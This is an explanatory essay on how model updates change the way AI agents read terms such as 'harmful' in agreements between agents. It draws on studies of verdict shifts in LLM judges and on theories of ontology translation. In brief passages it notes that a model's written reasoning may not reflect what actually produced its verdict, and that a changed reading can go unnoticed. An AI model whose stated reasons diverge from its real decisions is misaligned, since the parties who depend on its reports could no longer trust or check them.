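# Designing agreements between AI agents to survive ontology change

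## What is an agreement between AI agents, and how can an update change what it says?

An agreement between AI agents is a set of terms that two AI systems accept on behalf of people or companies, and that requires at least one side to do something, such as pay, deliver a service or keep a document private. Like a contract between people, it depends on what its words mean. But a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, and the new model may apply one of those words to different cases even though the text hasn't changed.

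Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products that meet four criteria: they work with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals by breaking them into steps, act on the world through software tools rather than only conversing, and can handle loosely specified tasks. Nearly all 30 run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one developer's update can alter many agents at once, including both parties to an agreement.

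### What agents agree on, and who enforces it

AI agents already buy things and trade with each other. By October 2026, a shopping agent could fill a cart and pay for it if the retailer allowed it, according to a trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which the company gave 69 employees a Claude agent each and let the agents buy and sell the employees' belongings. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without a person approving any of them. Sales like these finish quickly, so there is little time for an update to affect them.

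Standing agreements are more exposed to updates, and many of them concern services. Machine-readable service agreements are older than today's language models. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) cites a 2007 specification for agreements between web services. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose terms that fix an agent's inputs and outputs, the resources it may use, its time limit and its success criteria. Other terms govern data. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a travel agency's agent agrees with a family's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. It may spend at most 2,000 euros, use only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and send the family's passport only to the consulate.

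The form of the record varies. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases by agents, built on signed, tamper-evident records called mandates. A closed mandate authorises one finished purchase. An open mandate states only the user's limits and goals, and AP2 has a mode that lets the agent assemble and approve a purchase within them while the user is absent. The signature proves which limits the user approved, but the agent judges whether a particular cart falls within them. For dealings between companies, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a head agreement covering both firms' agents, with narrower agreements beneath it that list the tasks one agent may request of the other. The system rejects any request that isn't on the list and logs the refusal. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are also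 writing common protocols so that agents can communicate. A shared message format does not define what a word like "harmful" covers.

Legal enforcement depends on the people and companies behind the agents, because the law does not generally treat an agent as a person that can answer for a breach. UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations commission on trade law, has drafted a model law on automated contracting. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, and an agent's action counts as the action of whoever uses the agent for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise. A party cannot escape a contract merely because the outcome was surprising. But states may add an article that prevents the other side from relying on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A model law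 binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

Private contract terms can fill some of the gap. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted, lets the parties define which automated systems either side may use: systems on a list, systems that meet a technical or functional specification, or any suitable system. If the parties listed one exact version, an updated version is not on the list, and under one option in the draft, using it is a breach. The updated version would still qualify if the parties had specified only a function, such as screening listings for harmful goods, no matter how it does the screening.

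Ciliberto and colleagues add technical enforcement. The working agent runs inside a sandbox, and every action it requests must come with a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. This suits the 2,000-euro budget because checking it takes only arithmetic. The quality of a hotel is a matter of judgement, so the two sides fix a model and a prompt at signing and treat that model's rating as the truth. The system then enforces the rating whether or not it is accurate. They concede that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing".

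### Ontology, term, reading and interpreter

An *ontology* is the set of concepts an agent uses to sort and describe the world. Human ontologies have changed many times. The blog essay *Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives the example of fire and disease, which people once explained by spirits and curses, then by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria.

A *term* is a word or phrase in an agreement on which an obligation depends, such as "harmful listing". An agent's *reading* of a term is its pattern of yes, no and undecided verdicts when it applies the term to cases. This approach to meaning follows *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The parties can compare readings without inspecting a model's concepts, by showing both agents the same cases and recording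 their verdicts. The *contradiction rate* is the share of cases on which one agent answers yes and the other no, counting only cases that both agents decide.

The *interpreter* is whoever or whatever decides how a term applies to a disputed case. It may be a court, an arbitrator, one of the two agents or a third model. If the parties have not named one, each agent applies its own reading until someone objects.

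An *update* here means any change to an agent's weights, prompt, tools or serving software that can alter its judgements. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), a different system prompt or an independent model update can each change how an agent uses terms, so even agents that began as the same model can come to use them differently. An agent's reading of a term can change without a change in its ontology, as when a developer lowers a model's threshold for harm but adds no new concepts. A model may also gain finer concepts and still give the same verdicts as before on every case that anyone tests. When both agents run on the same model family, one update can shift both readings together, and the contradiction rate then stays low even though neither agent applies the term as it did at signing.

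The more drastic case, in which the old concepts no longer exist in the new model, is called an *ontological crisis* in AI theory. The term goes back to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which concerns a single agent and its goal. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its model changes to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so the goal refers to something the new model may not contain. The paper proposes a mathematical method for translating the goal into the new concepts.

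The idea spread through the web forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai extended it to people in a December 2012 post. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as the human example, and warns that a change of ontology in an AI system could go undetected until something goes wrong. In de Blanc's setting, the agent cannot plan until it has dealt with the mismatch, but a language model asked whether a listing is "harmful" will return a verdict even if its concepts no longer match those in use at signing. The other party to an agreement sees only that verdict, which makes the warning more pressing for agreements.

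### An invented example

In an invented example, a marketplace agent pays a moderation agent 10,000 a month to remove "harmful" listings within 24 hours, with a penalty of 50 for each one missed. The marketplace carries 20,000 listings a month. At signing, the two agents disagree about whether a listing is harmful in 1% of cases, or 200 a month. In month five, the moderation agent's developer updates it, and the disagreement rises to 4%, or 800 a month, although the wording of the agreement hasn't changed.

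For example, the old model might sort listings by the type of goods and count weapons, drugs and recalled products as "harmful". The new model might also have a concept of manipulative selling, and so remove a listing for an ordinary lamp whose page shows a fake countdown clock. It might leave up hunting knives, which the old model would have removed, because it now treats them as sports equipment.

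Which party loses from this depends on who interprets the agreement. Suppose the marketplace agent classes half of the contested listings as harmful, and the moderation agent classes that half as harmless. If the marketplace agent's reading governs, the penalties for those listings are 5,000 a month at signing (100 × 50) and 20,000 a month after the update (400 × 50), which is twice the monthly fee. If the moderation agent's reading governs, those penalties are zero in both periods. After the update, the marketplace then keeps paying its 10,000 monthly fee while 400 listings that its own agent classes as harmful stay up and another 400 that it classes as harmless come down.

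In commercial moderation, a model update can already change what a rule covers. OpenAI tells developers who use its moderation service that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies built on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". A business that removes every image scoring above 0.8 for "violence" could find that the same rule removes different images after an upgrade, even though the category's name hasn't changed. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two copies of one small language model on differently labelled moderation examples, then tested whether the copies agreed on the meaning of six terms. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and "harmful" was among those that failed. The researchers had set out to make the copies diverge, so the result shows that models with a common origin can interpret a term differently, but it doesn't estimate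 the effect of an ordinary update.

### Telling a changed reading from other failures

If contested listings on a marketplace rise from 200 to 800, the count alone does not show whether the facts changed or the updated agent reads the agreement differently. Sellers may have started to offer a new kind of product, or a regulator may have recalled a heater that was lawful last month. UNCITRAL's model law expressly allows terms that draw on a changing source of data, and if the parties tied "harmful" to an official recall list, a verdict that changes with the list follows the agreement as written. To check for a changed reading, the parties can replay the listings from month four through the updated agent, with the information available at the time, and compare its verdicts with those on record. Some verdicts may differ between two runs of the same version, so the difference indicates a changed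 reading only if it exceeds that background level.

In a breach, by contrast, the moderation agent judges a listing "harmful" but the listing is still up after 24 hours. Logs of verdicts and removals will show this if the verdicts are honest, an assumption Schoenegger and colleagues also have to make in their own scheme. Some cases fall in between. Removals take work, and an owner who picks an update because it finds less to remove has both changed the agent's reading of "harmful" and acted in bad faith. The replay would reveal the new reading but not the owner's motive.

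Vagueness is present in an agreement from the start, before any update. Schoenegger and colleagues describe one agent that instructs another to "flag high-risk cases". The first applies "high-risk" to any concern and the second only to severe ones, but both proceed as though they were enforcing the same policy. The 200 listings contested at signing result from this kind of vagueness, and better drafting could have reduced their number. If the mix of listings has stayed the same, the original mismatch accounts for about 200 of the 800 listings contested after month five, and the update accounts for the remaining 600.

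### Four mechanisms and three standards of success

Parties who expect updates have four main ways to keep an agreement stable. They can name a *pinned snapshot* (one frozen version of a model) as the interpreter. They can attach an *anchor set*, example cases with agreed verdicts, and test each updated agent against it. They can require *re-ratification*, fresh consent to the old or amended terms after a major update. Or they can add a *sunset clause*, which ends the agreement on a set date unless they renew it.

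Whether one of these has succeeded depends on what the parties want to preserve. They may want each listing to get the same verdict it would have gotten when the agreement was signed. They may want the agreement to keep serving its purpose, which here is to protect buyers. Or they may want continued consent, so that neither owner is bound by an interpretation it never accepted.

These standards can conflict. In an example from de Blanc's paper, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, but it then learns that there are five. The agent could keep the purpose by moving to the new end, or keep the old answer by stopping at position four, which the paper allows is just about plausible as well. In the marketplace, suppose the updated moderation agent removes a new kind of investment scam that the old version would have allowed. This serves the purpose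 by making buyers safer, but it changes the verdict, and the marketplace's owner never agreed to lose those sales.

Matching verdicts do not imply consent either. When two agents' readings differ, Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the agent with fewer decided verdicts on record adopt the other's reading and that both then retake the test. This reduces contradictions, but it leaves one owner with a reading that it may never have approved. One option in the draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner relies more on consent, because it lets a party whose own system produces an unexpected outcome give prompt notice that it refuses to be bound or that it accepts the result. Only the party using the system has this right, so in the example it would help the moderation agent's owner but not the marketplace.

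A pinned snapshot is meant to keep verdicts the same after an update, and an anchor set is meant to do the same for the cases it contains. Re-ratification and sunset clauses are meant to preserve the parties' consent. None of the four ensures by itself that the agreement still serves its purpose. For example, two owners could freely renew a lax reading of "harmful" that saves them both money but leaves buyers worse off. To guard against that, the parties would have to write down at signing why they wanted harmful listings removed, and that explanation would also need to be interpreted.

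## How far do a model's readings of the same terms move when it is updated?

The best available evidence comes from tests of language models as judges, in which a model reviews papers, grades essays or decides disputes. Researchers give an older and a newer version of a model the same cases and the same written instructions, then compare the verdicts. None of these studies observed two agents bound by an agreement, but the instructions correspond to the agreement's text, so a change in verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs is a changed reading.

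### How many verdicts change

The largest shifts appear in peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it had announced its decisions. Each model filled in the official review form, which includes a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a verdict to accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62%, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15% of them.

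Variation between runs is far too small to explain this. When Guo ran the same version twice on a sample of up to 24 papers, the verdict changed for between 0 and 5 papers. But the form makes reversals easy. In 473 of 475 reviews the models gave a 2 or a 3, the ratings on either side of the cutoff between verdicts, so a one-point change usually reversed the verdict.

More exact wording did not prevent such a shift in a test by Guo, who told the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or a 4. On 24 papers, Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The models saw one paper at a time, so each had to guess where the top 30% began, and the 30% figure gave them no way to check that guess.

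Neither version was clearly right. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews for the conference, much less often than Opus 4.6 and much more often than Opus 5.5. The conference's decisions are due on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered a test of how well each version's ranking predicts them.

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test that is closer to a contract dispute. It used 99 complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and disputed charges. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each decided all 99 under the same rules, and they reached the same verdict in 88. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, ten went from the customer to the exchange, and the exchange's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

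The article's three authors recommend panels of models over single models. They also help run Kleros, a dispute-resolution company that uses panels of human jurors, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a single model is unreliable. They don't report how many verdicts change when the same version decides the cases twice. But if the update had made no difference, a change would have been as likely to favour the customer as the exchange, and a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about once in 85 tests.

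The table sets these results beside some smaller shifts from Guo's main sample.

| Update | Cases | Verdicts that changed | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 papers | 95 (52%) | All to reject | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | 32 (53%) | All to reject | Guo |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 papers | 6 (25%) | All to reject | Guo |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 24 papers | 4 (17%) | 3 to accept, 1 to reject | Guo |
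| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 99 disputes | 11 (11%) | 10 to the exchange, 1 to the customer | Wolters Kluwer |
| GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 papers | 2 (8%) | 1 each way | Guo |

Because every verdict in the table is a yes or a no, the share that changed is the rate at which one party's agent running the old version would contradict the other party's agent running the new one. All six figures are higher than the 4% assumed for the marketplace after its update. A real marketplace would probably have a lower rate than these, because most of its listings are ordinary goods that any version would leave up, while a paper sent to a selective conference is often a close call. The changes would then fall mainly on the contested listings, which determine the penalties.

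The four updates from Opus 4.6 to 5.5 changed the model's verdicts by very different amounts. On Guo's main sample, the accepted share fell by 36 points from 4.6 to 4.7 and by 38 from 4.8 to 5, while the other two updates moved it by less than 10 points each. Across all the product lines Guo tested, five of the eleven updates between consecutive versions moved the share by no more than 12 points. A party can't assume that a small change in version number means a small change in verdicts, or that an update with little effect will be followed by another.

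A result for one term also doesn't carry over to another. The table shows the update from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 for both disputes and peer review. It clearly favoured the exchange in the disputes, but in peer review it moved only four papers, three of them towards acceptance, which is too few to show a trend.

### Average scores can hide changed verdicts

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether a model update can be summed up in one number, such as how much stricter the new version is, and found that scores shifted in no common direction across five pairs of older and newer models. Under a plan fixed before data collection, twelve models each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. It fell by 19 from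 Opus 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. All five shifts were larger than chance would produce.

The data refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version becomes stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stays the same. Agreement also changed in four of the five pairs, so a party that tracked only agreement would have noticed most of the updates.

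Using 100 human-graded essays as a reference for each version reduced the apparent 133-point fall in the average score to about zero. A similar correction helped much less with individual essays, reducing the typical error against the human scores across the twelve models only from 191 points to 160. An agreement that pays a bonus on an average grade could use such a correction to survive a model update, but one that passes or fails individual essays could not rely on it.

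The study has two weaknesses. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one hosted service, so a shift may come from the serving software or the model's weights, though both count as an update here. Sunkavalli also controlled the record that dates the research plan, and no outside body confirmed it.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found hardly any difference between versions. It audited neighbouring models on four sets of human-labelled judgements, most of which involve choosing the better of two answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and both were between a very small Qwen3 model and the next size up, so neither involved an update. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive releases of MiniMax M2, and none of those nine comparisons was statistically significant.

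That result is about accuracy, which can stay level while verdicts change. The audit's statistical test takes the cases that exactly one of the two versions got right and compares how many each version got right. If 100 verdicts went from right to wrong and another 100 went from wrong to right, the test would show no difference, although 200 verdicts had changed. Stable accuracy is reassuring to parties who care only that the agreement serves its purpose, but it gives little assurance to those who want each case to get the verdict it would have got at signing.

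In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found such offsetting changes between two small models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which each answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher on average, but its chance of answering correctly differed from Llama 3's by more than measurement error on 21% of the questions. It was higher on 11% and lower on 10%. Exam questions have fixed answers, so these figures don't apply directly to a term like "harmful".

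In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive models on a task closer to judgement, grading how relevant a passage is to a search query. They counted a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not. The regression rate was 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini but 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. It was 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, even though the newer version matched the human grades more often overall.

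Yu and colleagues also tried breaking the judgement into a fixed list of smaller questions, as a drafter might replace "harmful" with a checklist. This cut the regression rate from 28.0% to 11.5% for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but raised it from 4.8% to 11.5% for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. They suggest that explicit rules can make judgements more stable when a model changes a lot, but that when it changes only a little, the extra steps add more points at which the result can change.

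### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a way to describe what an update does to a judge beyond its average. They write the score that a model gives to a case as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the model's assessment of the case on several criteria, such as the soundness and novelty of a research proposal, and w is the weight on each criterion. The same constant b is added for every case. The function g turns the total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. An update can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response.

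A change in b is a change of *origin*, so all cases move up or down together and keep their order. Suppose the marketplace's moderation agent removes listings that score 5 or more for harm, and an update adds 1 point to every score. Raising the cutoff to 6 restores every old verdict. Zhang and Yang remedy this by calibrating, which means converting between the old scale and the new one.

Changing the relative weights in w can change the *order* in which an agent ranks cases. Suppose the old agent scores listings only by physical danger. A hunting knife scores 6 for danger, and a lamp sold with a fake countdown clock scores 1, so a cutoff of 5 removes only the knife. The new agent gives half the weight to danger and half to deception, on which the knife scores 0 and the lamp 8. The knife's total is now 3 and the lamp's is 4.5. Any cutoff low enough to remove the knife also removes the lamp,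 so no new cutoff brings back the old verdicts. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones and the cases are varied enough, some pairs of cases swap places, and no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new order. The parties then have to score the cases again with the new model or keep the old one.

A flattened g means the new model has lost *resolution*. It gives nearly every case the same score, so a cutoff passes almost everything or almost nothing. Calibration cannot fix this because the scores barely differ, so the remedy is to withhold the new model from use.

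Zhang and Yang found an example of each among three pairs of open-weight models, whose files they could freeze so that nothing else changed. The models scored research proposals derived from conference submissions, with flaws that human reviewers had verified. Between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, mostly the origin changed, and scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the order changed. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. These differences largely cancelled out, leaving an average shift of 0.11 that could have been chance.

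Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a sharp loss of resolution from version 3.1. Only the step from comments to score had failed, since the new version still wrote comments specific to each proposal and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones. When the two versions reviewed code, their scores stayed well spread, so the failure depended on the task.

Real updates rarely fit one class cleanly. Zhang and Yang also ran each version twice and compared which proposals made the top 30%. In all three pairs, the update replaced more of that group than a second run of the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Even the Qwen update therefore reordered some proposals, and calibration would not have restored their order. Before a new judge goes into use, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 model calls to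 find out which kind of change has occurred.

### Finding different faults, or weighing them differently

Zhang and Yang tested whether a new version reaches different verdicts because it knows more. If so, the parties could fix the problem by giving both versions the same information. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, they attached an identical list of facts to each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much.

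The test is weaker than it sounds, because the lists matched only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had verified. The researchers had deliberately kept evaluation out of the lists. A second kind of list, which named defects, matched 29% of the flaws. It narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not in a planned replication on Mistral. A list written by experts might do better, but nobody has tried one. For now, there is little reason to expect two versions of a model to agree on what is "harmful" merely because both can see the same product data.

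Guo swapped critiques between versions to separate finding faults in a paper from turning those faults into a rating. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 each reviewed the same 57 papers. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews, then asked each version to rate the papers from both sets of critiques, without seeing the papers themselves. The table shows the share of papers accepted.

| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
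|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Given the same critique, the newer version rated papers more leniently, but the content of its own critiques lowered its ratings. In the full reviews, the accepted share fell by 44 points, from 58% to 14%. Replacing the old critiques with the new ones accounts for a fall of 31 points, averaged over the two raters, while replacing the old rater with the new one accounts for a rise of 13. Opus 4.6 accepted far more papers in its full reviews than its own critiques supported (58% against 25%). That gap shrank from 33 points to 7 in Opus 5.5, which accounts for the remaining 26 points of the fall. For the Gemini pair, on 24 papers, the critiques accounted for 51 points of a 71-point fall.

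The newer critiques were harsher in tone and also listed more weaknesses. Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, keeping every technical point. On a pooled set of 79 papers, this reduced the effect of the critiques from 35 points to 24. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for similar shares, 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

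However, the division between finding and weighing depends on the set-up. When the raters could also see the paper, on a sample of 22, Opus 5.5 became the harsher rater by 14 points, but the critiques still had the larger effect, at 36 points.

Zhang and Yang reached a similar result using a different method. They had a separate model compare the written comments of the old and new versions wherever the score had moved by at least a point. The comments made the same assessment, with only the score changed, in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked the comparisons, so the exact shares are uncertain.

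In the marketplace, this would mean the updated agent removes more listings because it notices more in them, perhaps a missing safety label or a doubtful claim about a battery. The marketplace's owner might agree that each observation is true but object that nobody treated such things as harmful when the agreement was signed.

### A new threshold, a new standard of proof or a new concept

A model's verdict can change after an update for at least three reasons. The model may use the same concept with a different boundary. It may keep the concept and the boundary but require more evidence before accepting a disputed fact. Or it may use a different concept. Only the third is an ontology change, but a list of verdicts alone looks much the same in all three cases.

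In the Lemon disputes, Opus 4.8 seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than Opus 4.7. One customer disputed a payment of about 60 US dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had produced no authentication records for it. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim, and had not. The two versions differed over who loses when the evidence is weak, and nothing here suggests that they had different concepts of an unauthorised payment. According to Wolters Kluwer, the same stricter approach explains the other changed verdicts, including the one that changed in a customer's favour. That explanation rests on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the verdicts.

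For peer review, a changed threshold explains a good part of the shift. Guo also asked each version to place every paper on a percentile scale among all submissions. Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, and Opus 5.5 only to those it placed above the 52nd. The two Gemini versions used almost the same threshold, the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the newer one placed the median paper at 56.5 and the older one at 75. The other party to an agreement cannot distinguish a higher threshold from a lower placement of every case, and in Zhang and Yang's terms both are changes of origin.

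Guo then removed the effect of the thresholds by having each version accept the 30% of papers to which it gave the highest percentiles. The contradiction rate fell from 43% to 17% between the Opus versions, and from 55% to 17% between the Gemini versions. Two unrelated rankings would have contradicted each other on about 42% of papers. Some of the remaining 17% is ordinary variation between runs, but some of it arises because the versions rank the papers differently. On the papers they shared, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.87 or more for two runs of the same Opus version.

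Reordering shows that something other than the threshold has changed, but it doesn't show that the model has a new concept. Opus 4.6 already used the concept of novelty, bringing it up in 18% of its paper reviews, and later Claude models brought it up in 46% to 83%. Yu and colleagues had a model classify the causes of regressions between Gemini versions, and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. With their simpler prompt, the most common cause was too much weight on a single aspect of the passage, at 31%, and a further 14% came from reading the criteria too strictly. With the checklist, the most common cause was a stricter threshold, at 33%. Another 18% involved neither a new threshold nor a new concept, because the new version reasoned soundly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning.

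Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating a judge's threshold from the judge's ability to tell cases apart. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to language models and points out that two models can tell cases apart equally well but have very different thresholds. The method requires correct answers to compare the verdicts with. A bank can find out later whether a payment was fraudulent, but two parties who disagree about whether a countdown clock is "harmful" may have no correct answer to check against.

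Zhang and Yang's formula has a similar limit. It assumes that the old and new versions assess each case on the same criteria, and Zhang and Yang concede that their own comparison of comments casts doubt on this. An old moderation model that recognised manipulative selling but gave it no weight would return the same verdicts as one that lacked the concept. To find out which kind they had, the parties would have to ask the old model directly which listings use manipulative tactics. If it could pick out the lamp with the fake countdown clock, a one-line change to its instructions would bring it into line with the new version. If it could not, the same change would have no reliable effect.

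## Which terms can be translated into a new set of concepts?

When an updated agent uses different concepts from its predecessor, the parties have to translate each old term into the new concepts. Some terms translate much better than others. One line of theory gives a procedure for translating a definition from an old model of the world into a new one. Another gives conditions under which a translation must exist, which a drafter can use to choose terms before any update.

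### Mapping new concepts onto old ones

De Blanc's proposed method for ontological crises matches each state in the agent's new model to the state or states it most resembles in the old one. Each model is a list of possible states, with rules for how every action changes the state and what the agent observes in it. To decide whether a new state meets an old definition, the agent looks up its match in the old model and applies the definition there.

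In the corridor example, where four positions turn out to be five, the agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. To score a possible map, de Blanc translates a new position into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of a step, and translates that result back. The closer this comes to the new model's own prediction, the better the map. The score also covers the same test in the other direction, using a second map from old to new, and a comparison of what the agent expects to see. A program then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. The best map from ten runs was this:

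| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal of standing at the right end translates without ambiguity, because only the new right end matches the old one. A rule barring the agent from old position 2 would be harder to translate. It would bar new position 2 and allow 1, 4 and 5, but new position 3 only half matches old position 2, and neither model determines whether the agent may stand there. The parties would have to add a rule for that case, such as treating every partial match as barred.

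De Blanc's program also settled on several different solutions when it started from random maps, so two parties who each ran it could translate the same term differently. The method requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and de Blanc concedes that it would take too much computation for large models. Nobody can write out a language model's concepts as a short list of states, so the method is useful here mainly to illustrate what translation involves.

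In the corridor, the agent can see the right end directly, and that position translates without trouble. The middle positions all look the same to the agent, so their translation is ambiguous. This suggests to drafters that terms may be easier to translate when they refer to things an agent can observe directly.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more general condition. A *latent* is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a physicist uses temperature to explain thermometer readings. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, predict the same observations but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latents determine hers, whichever ones he uses.

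Which terms can be translated depends on two properties of a latent Λ and a pair of observations X₁ and X₂. The first is *mediation*, which means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about either observation from the other.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container is very close to being one. Measuring any small region of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the movements of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant region, which is mediation.

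The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the two observations, and that each agent's latents mediate between those observations. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latents determine her latent if and only if it is a natural latent.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's latents mediate between the two observations, and so contain all the information the observations share. This shared information includes Alice's latent, because each observation alone determines it, so Bob's latents must determine it too. The requirement that each observation alone determines Alice's latent is also necessary. Bob could use the first observation as his latent, because an observation trivially mediates between itself and anything else. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so the first observation alone must determine her latent. The same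 argument applies to the second observation.

A drafter can treat Alice as the old version of an agent and Bob as the new one. The first half of the proof requires only that Alice's latent be redundant, so redundancy is the property to look for in a term. A term is redundant if either of two records is enough on its own to determine whether it applies. Any new model that fully explains the link between those records then contains the information needed to apply the term, though that information may be spread across several concepts.

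### How much error the theorem allows

Few real quantities meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates error. They illustrate it with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches.

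After seeing one batch, an observer has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other batch, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because heads and tails are almost equally likely to be the majority for those coins.

The theorem then implies that an agent that knows only the bias can have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. This limit is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058. An agent has about the same uncertainty about a yes-or-no question that it can answer correctly about 98% of the time.

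The example suggests that a drafter should put a term's boundary where few cases fall. "Mostly heads" translates well because few of the possible coins are nearly fair. In Guo's peer-review test, by contrast, almost every rating was next to the cutoff between accept and reject.

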